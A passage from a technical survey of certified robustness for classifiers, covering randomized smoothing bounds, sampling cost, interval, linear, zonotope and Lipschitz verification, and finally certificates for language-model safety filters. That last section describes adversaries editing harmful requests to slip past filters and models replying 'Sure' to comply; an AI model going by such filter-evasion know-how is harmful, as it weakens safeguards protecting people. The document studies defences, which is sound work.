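Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same amount from the average score however much the scores vary. With 100,000 copies that all score 1, the confidence limit is 0.994, which certifies four flipped bits. Counting labels certifies nine when all 100,000 copies get the same label. An empirical Bernstein bound, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, also uses the variance of the scores in the sample. For 10,000 copies with an average score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 0.894, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.881. Counting labels gives 0.890 when 90% of the copies are labelled c. Scores are therefore worth using when they vary little and the confidence limit takes their variance into account.

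One can also turn each score into a random vote that goes to c with probability equal to the score. The number of votes for c is then binomial, with success probability equal to the mean score, so Clopper–Pearson applies again. However, the bound no longer gets tighter when the scores have a small variance.

### What the model calls cost

Sampling accounts for nearly all the time needed to compute a certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 photographs in the test collection would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. The region bound is computed once for all inputs and adds only a few milliseconds.

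Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies of each text per certificate, so certifying a test set of 1,000 texts takes five million model calls. Their classifier was small by current standards. With a large language model that took one second per call, certifying a single text would take 83 minutes without parallel computing.

Sampling can take much less computation per input on graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues drew a million noisy copies of their citation network, and each run of the model labeled all the articles at once, so the same million runs supplied the votes for every article.

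### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

When N is fixed, most of the copies used on easy texts are unnecessary. Certifying a text against three changed words under 90% masking requires p_A above 0.771. At α = 0.001, an ideal procedure needs about 57 copies on average if the true p_A is 0.95, but about 30,000 if it is 0.78.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) fixes the radius in advance and samples randomized copies of the input in stages. After each stage, the procedure certifies the radius, gives up, or continues with a much larger set of fresh copies. With four stages, each may fail with probability at most α/4. In Voráček's comparison, the stages used 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies.

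Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p_A at once with probability 1 − α. Sampling can then stop at any time based on the current interval. One construction computes a new interval each time the sample doubles and allows the k-th interval a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long sampling continues.

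His other construction is based on betting. For each possible value p of p_A, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will get the label c, at odds that are fair if p is the true value. In a fair game, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the procedure rules out p if that happens. The bets don't depend on p, so one record of the votes is enough to run all the games, and a binary search finds the values that remain.

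The table gives the average number of copies per image on CIFAR10 with Gaussian noise, for two separately trained models.

| Radius to certify | Stages, model 1 | Betting, model 1 | Stages, model 2 | Betting, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

Both methods use far fewer copies than the usual 100,000. Betting reduces the number by a further 17% to 73%, depending on the model and the radius.

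These figures are for deciding a single radius. Methods that look for the largest radius save less. Park and colleagues tested one that sets the number of copies from a pilot sample and another that stops early, each with a maximum of 10,000 copies. On CIFAR10, the first used 5,883 copies on average and the second used 7,281. For text, a confidence sequence could save more, because the radius is a whole number. Under 90% masking, certifying three changes requires a p_A of 0.771, and certifying four requires 0.844. Once the interval for p_A lies between those values, the certified radius is 3 and further copies can't change it.

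*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for Gaussian noise, the usual number of copies can be cut by a factor of 100 or 1,000 with little loss of radius. The table of caps above suggests that this is also true for masking but not for bit flips. If 95% of the copies agree, cutting their number from 100,000 to 1,000 leaves the certified radius for masking at five words. For bit flips with a unanimous vote, the same cut lowers the radius from nine bits to four.

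### Predicting the vote instead of sampling it

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid most of the sampling over noisy images at test time by calculating with the model's output probabilities instead. They report that this reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten. Their certificates apply to changes measured by straight-line distance between images, so they do not cover replaced words.

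RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input. To guard against overestimates, Park and colleagues compare the predictions with sampled limits on a separate set of images and find an amount δ at least as large as most of the overestimates. At test time, they run the second network once and subtract δ from its prediction. Across four image collections, certified accuracy was at most 0.84 percentage points below that of full sampling with 10,000 copies. Preparing the training data takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 when the alternative is one of the adaptive methods.

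The guarantee is weaker than the usual one in two ways. The main comparison allows every method a failure probability α of 0.25, whereas the usual value is 0.001. For RRISE, this probability is also an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images. A Clopper–Pearson limit has its stated failure rate on every input, but the RRISE limit could be wrong every time on certain inputs as long as they are rare. This is a serious weakness if an adversary can choose which inputs to submit.

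### Errors that void a certificate

A correct bound proves nothing unless the limit put into it is valid. A common mistake is to use the same copies to choose c and to compute its limit, as in the procedure that Seferis and colleagues print. The label with the most votes may lead by chance, which the formula for the limit ignores. If two labels are exactly tied in probability, either can get too many votes by chance, so the failure probability can reach 2α. The harm is usually smaller when the radius requires p_A well above one half, because then only one label can come close to the requirement. Choosing c from a separate sample of 100 copies avoids the problem and adds almost no computation.

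Voráček notes that a failed attempt uses up α, leaving none for another test with more copies. If a text's p_A is just below the requirement, certifying it 1,000 times at α = 0.001 and keeping the best result gives it up to a 63% chance of passing. An ordinary confidence interval that is recomputed after every new copy is certain to exclude the true p_A eventually. Repeated checks are valid only with a method designed for them, such as a confidence sequence.

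Other certificates rely on an extra estimated quantity that has no confidence limit, such as RanMASK's factor for copies that show a changed word. *MaskPure* (2024), which masks words and has a language model fill the gaps before classification, uses the same approximation. It reports a median of one certified word at 10% masking, although no valid bound from p_A alone can certify any change at masking rates below 50%.

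Error can also come from a model that judges the answers. Seferis and colleagues have a language model decide whether each answer belongs to the majority group. If this judge is wrong at rate ε in both directions and the limit on its reported share is q, they correct the limit to (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This correction is safe only if ε is no larger than the true error rate. With q = 0.9 and an assumed ε of 0.1, the formula gives 1, although the true share could be 0.9 if the judge never errs. They also prove that when ε is unknown, q is a valid limit if q is above one half and ε is below it. Using q is therefore safer, though it still assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely.

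Choosing the noise level based on the test text causes two problems. If someone tries 20 masking rates, each with fresh copies at α = 0.05, and reports the largest radius, the failure probability may be as high as 64%. Dividing α by 20 would bring it back to at most 5%, but the proof would still not hold, because it assumes the same rate for x and x', and a system that picks the best rate for each text may pick different ones.

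The masking rate therefore has to be chosen beforehand using other texts, unless the proof allows the noise to depend on the input, as AdaptDel's does for text length. Huang and colleagues describe earlier methods for images that instead corrected Cohen's certificate as test inputs arrived. Each answer then depended on earlier ones, so an early error could spread, and the system had to keep a growing record of past inputs.

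## Bounds that use more knowledge of the model

On small inputs, one can check every permitted change and compare the result with the certificates. Lee and colleagues did this for their black-and-white images of digits, where an adversary has 784 ways to change one pixel and 306,936 ways to change two.

| Changed pixels r | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Robust but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
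| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% | 15.2% |

At r = 2, the bound fails to certify 22.6% of the images, but about two thirds of those are robust. Some of this gap may come from the one-half condition, which is stricter than necessary with ten labels, and some from sampling error in p_A.

Neither explanation applies to the smoothed decision trees in the same article, which have two labels and a p_A that can be computed exactly. The trees predict a property of molecules from 1,024 bits that record chemical substructures. Averaged over the training data, the region bound on the label's probability was 0.358 below the true worst case for one changed bit and 0.402 below it for two. A gap of 0.358 would reduce a true worst case of 0.85 to a bound of 0.49, which is below the 0.5 needed for a certificate.

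### Why a tight bound can be far from the truth

Suppose x has five bits, the noise flips each with probability 0.2, and f outputs c when at least three bits keep their values from x. Then p_A is 0.942. If the adversary changes two bits, the true vote for c falls to 0.654, so c still wins, but the region bound is only 0.342. The table compares f with the worst classifier that has the same p_A.

| Changed bits in the copy | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Worst classifier outputs c | f outputs c |
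|---|---|---|---|---|
| both same as x | 0.64 | 0.04 | 100% | 99.2% |
| one same as x | 0.32 | 0.32 | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| both same as x' | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0% | 51.2% |

Most of the difference comes from the last row. When both changed bits have the adversary's values, the other three can still outvote them, and f outputs c about half the time. The worst classifier with the same p_A as f ignores those three bits.

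A classifier can't be this sensitive to many bits at once. Let D_i be the difference between c's share among copies that keep bit i and its share among copies that flip it. Changing bit i lowers the vote by (1 − 2β)D_i. Bit i alone contributes β(1 − β)D_i² to the variance of the votes. The bits flip independently, so these contributions can't add up to more than the whole variance, p_A(1 − p_A). The squared losses from changing each bit separately therefore add up to at most

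p_A(1 − p_A)(1 − 2β)² / (β(1 − β)).

For p_A = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the squared losses in p_A from changing each bit on its own sum to at most 0.2025. The region bound allows a loss of 0.30 from one changed bit, but at most two of a digit's 784 binary pixels could cause a loss that large. If the vote depended equally on 100 pixels, changing any one of them would lower p_A by at most 0.045. The region bound has to cover the case where the adversary changes one of the few sensitive pixels, even if the classifier has none.

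### Exact answers for decision trees

A decision tree tests one bit at a time and follows a branch after each test until it reaches a label. Under bit-flip noise, a noisy copy of x takes the same branch as x with probability 1 − β at each test, and the other branch with probability β. The probability of reaching label c from a node is therefore a weighted average of the probabilities from its two branches. Computing these averages from the labels up to the root gives p_A without sampling.

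The same recursion finds the worst x'. For every node and every k up to r, the algorithm stores the lowest probability of c that the adversary can reach with k changes at or below that node. The adversary can use one change to flip the node's own bit, which swaps the two weights, and divide the others between the branches. Lee and colleagues allow each bit only once in the tree, so a change in one branch doesn't affect the other, and the algorithm can try each division of k using the stored values. This takes a few operations per node when r is small.

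For example, let x be three ones. The tree tests bit 1 first, then bit 2 if bit 1 is a one or bit 3 if bit 1 is a zero. It outputs c if the second test finds a one. With β = 0.2, p_A is 0.80. Changing bit 1 leaves the probability at 0.80, changing bit 3 lowers it to 0.68, and changing bit 2 lowers it to 0.32. The exact worst case is 0.32, while the region bound gives 0.20.

Smoothing made the trees more robust as well as easier to analyse. Without it, an adversary could always push the predicted probability for a molecule all the way to the wrong answer by changing a single bit. But the method applies only to trees with no repeated tests, and a network has no similar structure to make the worst x' easy to find.

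### More measurements of the same classifier

Measuring f under a second kind of noise can also rule out the worst classifier. If the second noise in the five-bit example flips each bit with probability 0.5, all 32 strings are equally likely. The real f outputs c on exactly half of them, but the worst classifier above outputs c on about 72%, so the second measurement excludes it.

Here the two measurements together determine f completely. A classifier that outputs c on half of the strings can have a p_A of at most 0.942, and it reaches this only if those strings are the 16 nearest to x, as they are for f. The proven bound therefore rises from 0.342 to the true value of 0.654. Most classifiers aren't this extreme, and sampled shares have some error, so the gain would usually be smaller.

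*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for continuous inputs such as images. The smoothed classifier keeps its original noise, and the additional noises are used only to compute the certificate, so accuracy stays the same. An extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the worst classifier that matches all the measured shares. Each new measurement can only shrink the set of candidate classifiers, so the bound never gets worse, apart from the extra sampling error.

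Their analysis also shows that a bound based on a single measurement can be very loose. For uniform noise in a ball and a decision boundary shaped like a narrow cone, the gap between the bound and the true vote approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In the extreme case, the label gets almost every vote on x', but the bound guarantees none. If the shape is known to be a cone with its tip at x, measurements under two well-chosen noise distributions are enough to find its angle and compute the true vote.

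They also tested networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the label's share rose when they slightly enlarged the ball of noise. They prove that the usual bound can't be exact for such images. But sampling error could produce a rise in about half of the cases if the two shares were nearly equal.

With enough noise distributions, the bound can get arbitrarily close to the true value. The proof works by dividing the input space into a grid and measuring f in each cell, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension. Even with a few distributions, finding the worst-case classifier is a difficult optimisation problem on continuous inputs, and Ettedgui and colleagues did not build a working certificate.

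Discrete inputs should make that optimisation easier. With two flip rates, the relative probability of a copy depends on how many bits flip in the whole input, so the positions that x and x' share no longer cancel. Two changed pixels in a digit image give 3 × 783 = 2,349 regions, which an ordinary linear program can handle.

Other methods measure how the vote changes near x. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the smoothed classifier's gradient as well as its value. Ettedgui and colleagues consider even first derivatives extremely demanding to compute. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) instead uses a second noise distribution, and notes that existing certificates don't go beyond second-order derivatives because higher derivatives are hard to exploit.

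For bits, the difference D_i plays the role of a gradient, and the copies already drawn for p_A are enough to estimate it without further model calls. At β = 0.2, about 20,000 of 100,000 copies flip a given pixel. Reweighting the votes on the copies that keep the pixel and those that flip it gives an estimate of the true vote after changing that pixel. With 99.9% confidence, the estimates for all 784 pixels are simultaneously within about two percentage points of the true values. The method soon becomes impractical at larger radii, since only about 32 copies flip any given set of five pixels.

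It also fails for text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and 90% uniform noise, a given new token appears at a given position in only about three of 100,000 copies. Masked copies of x never contain a new token, so measurements at any set of masking rates can't show how f responds to one. Further measurements can therefore tighten the masking bound, but they can't increase the maximum radius it can certify.

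### Boxes around synonyms

Someone who has the model's weights can certify f itself, without noise or voting. The certificate then holds with certainty, and classifying a text takes only one call to the deployed model. Exact certification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so practical methods compute an outer bound on the scores that the permitted texts can produce.

Two 2019 papers brought interval bound propagation (IBP) from images to text: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues). In the first, the adversary may replace every word with a synonym from that word's list.

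1. For each word, take the vectors of all its permitted synonyms and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits form a box that contains every permitted vector.
2. At a linear layer, compute each output's upper limit by multiplying the positive weights by the inputs' upper limits and the negative weights by their lower limits. Reverse the limits to get the lower one.
3. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the function to both limits. At a product of two values, take the smallest and largest of the four products of their limits.
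4. Certify the text if c's lower limit exceeds every other label's upper limit.

A two-word review shows how this can fail. The adversary may replace "good" with "fine" and "film" with "movie", and the words have these vectors:

good (2, 0), fine (1, 1), film (0, 1), movie (1, 0).

The network adds the two word vectors to get (a, b), computes u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(a), and gives the score 2u − v − 1.5. It classifies the review as positive if the score is positive.

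| Text | a | b | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| good movie | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| fine film | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| fine movie | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

All four scores are positive, so the classifier is robust on this review. IBP's boxes put a between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, so in the next layer u is between 1 and 5 and v is between 1 and 3. The lower bound on the score is then 2 × 1 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5. Because this bound is negative, IBP can't certify the review.

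The limit of −2.5 is too low for two reasons. The boxes contain points that belong to no word, such as (1, 0) for the first word, and the lowest score in the boxes is −0.5. The rest of the gap, from −0.5 down to −2.5, comes from treating u and v separately. The limit combines u = 1, which requires a = 1, with v = 3, which requires a = 3.

### Training a model to fit its bound

Jia and colleagues found that intervals certify almost nothing on an ordinary network but work well on one trained to minimise a combination of the usual loss and the largest loss that the intervals allow. The table gives their results on IMDB film reviews. The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the two columns.

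| Model and training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, random synonyms added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, trained on the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of word vectors, trained on the interval bound | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM, trained on the interval bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

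For the best model, the gap is only 0.8 percentage points, although the median review has 10³¹ permitted versions. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. RanMASK needs five million model calls for 1,000 texts.

Training on the bound lowers the convolutional model's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The model trained this way reaches only 86% even on its training data, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Training shrinks the bound's errors by restricting the model to functions whose outputs intervals can bound closely, which may exclude the most accurate functions.

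Box bounds also work better with word vectors trained for them. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that moves each word's vector before they compute the box. Without it, they couldn't get certified accuracy above 52.2%. They also considered treating all synonyms as one word, which would have made certification trivial, but linking synonyms of synonyms put 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group that contained both "good" and "terrible".

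The boxes suit an adversary who may change every word. If the adversary may change only a few words, but at any position, each position still needs its own box, and together the boxes include texts the adversary can't produce, such as those with every word changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead use a simplex, a shape whose corners here are the original text and all texts with one substitution. For δ substitutions, they move every other corner δ times as far from the original, so that the simplex contains every text with up to δ substitutions.

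On the two-word review with δ = 2, every corner has u = 3 and v between 0 and 4. The lower limit on the score is 6 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, which certifies the review. This limit is below the true minimum of 1.5 because the enlarged simplex extends beyond the real texts.

They tested convolutional classifiers against typos in which each letter could be replaced only by the character on one neighbouring key. A film-review sentence could still have up to 1.4 million versions with three typos. The table shows the results for these sentences, and its last column comes from checking every version.

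| Training | Accuracy | Under the HotFlip attack | True robust accuracy, three typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on attacked examples does slightly better against the attack than training on the bound. But the exhaustive check shows that the resulting model can still be fooled by some other set of typos on nearly two thirds of the sentences that withstand the attack.

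Huang, Stanforth and colleagues count two forward passes per certificate, one for each limit. But the first layer has to process every text with one substitution, up to 722 texts for their AG News items. This is still far fewer than the 260,282 versions with up to two typos.

Depth is the main obstacle to using intervals on larger models. A linear layer multiplies the width of the intervals by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If that sum is 2 at each layer, the intervals are 4,096 times as wide after twelve layers, even if the real changes cancel out. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried intervals on BERT and got no usable result. Its method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions, only slightly more than Jia and colleagues' small convolutional network.

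### Linear bounds for transformers

Linear relaxation avoids part of the interval error by bounding each value with linear functions of earlier values instead of fixed numbers. In the two-word example, substituting the definitions of u and v turns the score into a + 2b − 1.5. Its lowest value in the boxes is −0.5, up from −2.5. The review is still uncertified, but the only remaining error comes from the boxes.

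*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language models. The main difficulty was self-attention, in which each word's representation becomes a weighted average over all the words. The weights come from products of two vectors, and both vectors can change when the adversary changes a word. These products are not linear, so the method has to enclose each one between two planes.

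Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, where x and y are now single values inside the network. Since x − l_x and u_y − y can't be negative, neither can their product. Multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The plane on the right lies above xy by (x − l_x)(u_y − y). The maximum of this error is the product of the two interval widths, so it quadruples when both widths double. The wider output intervals then cause larger errors in the next layer.

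*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines this plane with a second one that is exact on the other two edges. If x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 0 and 2, the planes are A = 2x + y − 2 and B = 3y. At x = 3 and y = 0, the product is 0, A is 4 and B is 0. At x = 1 and y = 2, the product is 2, A is 2 and B is 6.

Using the lower of the two planes, A and B, at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound is not linear, and carrying both planes through every layer would take exponentially growing time. Liu and colleagues write the lower plane as A − ReLU(A − B) and apply the existing linear bounds for ReLU. Since ReLU(t) is at least λt for any λ between 0 and 1, this gives the upper bound (1 − λ)A + λB. Shi and colleagues' plane is the case λ = 0. One version of Liu and colleagues' method selects a plane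 by a fixed rule. The other searches for the best mixture of the two planes and stops as soon as it can certify the text.

They tested it on 140 certification tasks for each of ten small sentiment-analysis transformers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It gave tighter bounds than Shi and colleagues' method on most tasks but took longer. Liu and colleagues still treat the 2020 method as the state of the art and say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

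Time and memory are as much of a problem as precision. With 50 words and 768 values per word, a layer has 38,400 values. Writing each of them as a linear function of all the values in another layer takes about 1.5 billion coefficients for the lower limits and the same number for the upper limits. Shi and colleagues reduce this at the attention layers by expressing the limits directly in terms of the words that the adversary may change. For one such word, that takes about 29 million coefficients. This approach reduces the computation for the remaining backward substitutions by a factor proportional to the text length.

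The number of attention scores still grows with the square of the input length, since every word has a score for every other word. If each layer's bounds require substituting back through all the earlier layers, doubling the number of layers also roughly quadruples the number of substitutions.

These certificates also cover a narrower set of changes than the smoothing methods. They let the vectors at chosen positions move by up to a distance ε, so a synonym is covered only if its vector is within ε of the original word's. Certifying against an adversary who can choose any two of 50 words takes 1,225 separate checks, one for each pair.

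### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to track values that vary together. It has a centre and a list of directions, called generators, and contains every point formed by adding to the centre each generator multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. If a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, its output bends at zero, so the method needs a larger zonotope that covers every possible output.

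In the two-word review, one generator per word is enough. "Good" and "fine" lie at the ends of the segment (1.5 + 0.5e₁, 0.5 − 0.5e₁), where e₁ runs from −1 to 1, and "film" and "movie" lie at the ends of (0.5 + 0.5e₂, 0.5 − 0.5e₂), where e₂ has the same range. When the two vectors are added, the generators cancel in a + b, which is exactly 3. The score is 2.5 − 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, with a minimum of 1.5. This is the true worst case, so the zonotope certifies a review that the intervals could not. With more synonyms per word, the vectors usually don't lie on one segment, and the bound is again somewhat loose.

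Gregory Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in 2021 with DeepT, which covers synonym substitutions. Attention makes the list of generators grow quickly because multiplying two zonotopes produces products of their generators, and each result may need a new generator to cover them. Twelve attention heads reading 50 words compute 30,000 scores per layer, so a few layers could add hundreds of thousands of generators. Every later value needs a coefficient for each of them. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), verifiers keep the computation fast by occasionally removing some generators. The smaller list must still cover everything the removed generators covered for the bound to stay valid, and this makes the bound looser.

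### Lipschitz bounds for edit distance

Intervals and linear bounds assume a fixed number of positions, so inserted and deleted tokens cause the same problem as in a Hamming certificate. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a method called LipsLev to certify robustness within an edit distance measured in characters. For each label other than c, LipsLev computes a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much one edit can change the margin between c's score and that label's. It then divides the margin by G and rounds down, and the certified radius is the smallest result over these labels.

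The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Values inside the network are real vectors, so ordinary edit distance doesn't apply to them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a generalisation called ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. Each layer can increase the ERP distance by at most a fixed factor.

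- For the layer that turns characters into vectors, the factor is the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer combines q neighbouring vectors using q weight matrices, and its factor is the sum of the norms of those matrices.
- ReLU and adding up the vectors at all positions have a factor of 1.
- In the final layer, the factor is the norm of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

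G is the product of these factors. If they are 1 for the character layer, 3 for the convolutional layer and 0.5 for the final layer, one edit can change the margin by at most 1.5, so a margin of 4 certifies two edits. The classifier runs only once, since G doesn't depend on the text. The bound is loose because it assumes one edit causes the worst case at every layer. In a convolutional layer, for instance, all q contributions would have to point in the same direction.

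Networks trained in the usual way have constants too large to certify anything. On SST-2 sentences, these networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but their constants were between 129 and 2,850 and no sentences were certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer by its factor during training. This keeps the overall constant at or below 1, but it lowered accuracy on the same sentences to between 63% and 67%.

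For each collection, the next table shows the model version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The "True" figures come from checking every text one edit away. The Fake-News figures use only 50 texts.

| Texts | Accuracy | True, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits | Time to check every edit | LipsLev time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 29 s | 0.0097 s |
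| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 2.3 s | 0.0022 s |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 979 s | 0.014 s |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 130 s | 0.0047 s |

The interval method is no use here because, to handle insertions and deletions, it has to run most of the network on every altered text. That takes about as long as an exhaustive check and gives a worse answer. LipsLev is much faster, but the article overstates the speedup as four to seven orders of magnitude. The printed times differ by factors of about 900 to 165,000, or three to five orders.

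Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute, because it sums the vectors at all positions instead of averaging them. The margin can then grow with length, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same.

CERT-ED, the word-deletion method covered earlier, took 3.3 seconds per film review, roughly 700 times as long as LipsLev, although the hardware may differ. But it was far more accurate, with 88.3% on film reviews and 91.7% on AG News. Its radii count words, and one character edit can amount to two word edits, because adding a space splits a word and deleting a space joins two words. Its median radii of two and three words therefore cover any single character edit on at least half of the texts in each collection, compared with 31.4% and 38.8% for LipsLev.

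All the LipsLev models in these tests have a single convolutional layer. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because attention multiplies vectors together, so the effect of changing one grows with the size of the others. Most also take word pieces as input, and changing one character can alter how the text splits into pieces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe both as open problems.

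### How the families compare

| Family | Access needed | Cost per text | Models reached | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with p_A alone | labels only | thousands of model calls | any, including large language models | allows for every classifier with the same p_A |
| Smoothing with more measurements | labels under several noises | more calls and a harder optimisation | mostly theory and image classifiers | allows for every classifier that matches the measurements |
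| Exact search on smoothed trees | the whole tree | one recursion, no sampling | trees that test each bit at most once | none |
| Intervals | weights | about two passes, plus the first layer on each substitution for a simplex | shallow convolutional networks, LSTMs and small attention models | boxes contain points that are not words, and values vary separately |
| Linear relaxation | weights | grows steeply with length and depth | small transformers such as TinyBERT | planes around products and other nonlinear steps |
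| Zonotopes | weights | grows with the number of generators | transformers | nonlinear steps and removed generators |
| Lipschitz constants | weights | one pass | convolutional networks with one layer | multiplies the worst cases of all layers |

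## Certificates for the safety filters of language models

A language model answers requests in free text, so it has no fixed list of labels for random copies to vote on. Certifying such a system requires a yes-or-no question about every copy. Chen and colleagues describe three: whether a filter marks the request as harmful, whether the reply begins with a particular word, and whether a judge finds the whole reply safe.

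In a safety filter, the base classifier f scores a request near 1 if it looks harmful and near 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed filter averages the scores over random copies of the request and flags it when the average reaches a threshold τ. The adversary alters a harmful request to get it past the filter, so p_A is the average score on the original request. The certificate proves that p_adv, the average score on the altered request, is still at least τ.

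The question about the first word relies on models often beginning with "Sure" when they comply with a harmful request. Here f is the probability that the reply does not begin with "Sure", and the threshold is 1 − 1/|V|. The most likely first word always has a probability of at least 1/|V|, so a certificate would prove that "Sure" is not the most likely first word. It would not rule out replies that comply in other words.

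A judge can assess the whole reply, and g(x) is then the share of random copies that get a safe reply. The same method could certify that a model's code works or that its answers to maths problems are correct. The method assumes that the judge is always right.

### Why only the filter gets numbers

With masking, p_adv is at most β^r, however well f performs. Chen and colleagues mask lightly, with β = 0.1 or 0.25, because a short harmful request depends on a few words and heavy masking would hide them. At β = 0.1 and r = 2, p_adv is at most 0.01. For the judge's question, that would guarantee only that 1% of replies are safe. For the first word and a vocabulary of 30,000, certifying robustness to even one changed token would require masking more than 99.99% of the tokens.

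The filter avoids this problem because its designer can choose the threshold. The filter can raise an alarm when very few copies look harmful, as long as harmless requests almost never produce such copies. To set the threshold, Chen and colleagues classify 100,000 random copies of a harmless request from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. If f flags none of them, the true share of flagged copies is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence, and they use this bound as the threshold for β = 0.1. The table shows what masking can certify with this threshold.

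| Changed tokens r | Largest possible p_adv | Least p_A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.900046 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.990046 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.999046 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.999946 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | none |

With a threshold of one half, masking at this rate could not certify robustness to even one changed token. The appendix also states that the radius drops from four to at most one if f misjudges more than one copy in 100,000. By the masking formula, however, the radius would still be three with two wrong copies in 100,000.

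### Average radii on AdvBench

The main experiment uses harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, with β = 0.1 and a million random copies per request. A diffusion language model, which generates text by removing noise, tries to restore each copy. A chat model then labels the restored copy "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives the average certified radius for four chat models, and its last row gives an upper limit based on meaning.

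| Base filter | Masking (tokens) | Uniform noise (tokens) | Character noise (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| "Human" ceiling | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The character column counts changed characters, so its much larger average radius is not evidence that character noise protects better. Replacing "bomb" with another four-letter word can take four character changes, more than the average radius of 3.84, but is probably only one token change.

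Heavier noise made these certificates weaker. With Llama-3-8B as the filter, raising β from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered the average radius from 1.82 to 1.44 for masking and from 1.54 to 1.06 for uniform noise. On news topics, heavier masking raised the radius because the threshold was one half. With a threshold near zero, light masking can certify up to four changes, and heavier masking mainly hides the words that make the request harmful.

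### What a tiny threshold costs

At τ = 0.000046, the smoothed filter raises an alarm if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Suppose the request is "how to make a cake" and the noise masks "cake" in 10% of the copies. If the repair model fills that gap with something dangerous in one of every thousand masked copies, one copy in 10,000 overall looks harmful, and the filter blocks this harmless request.

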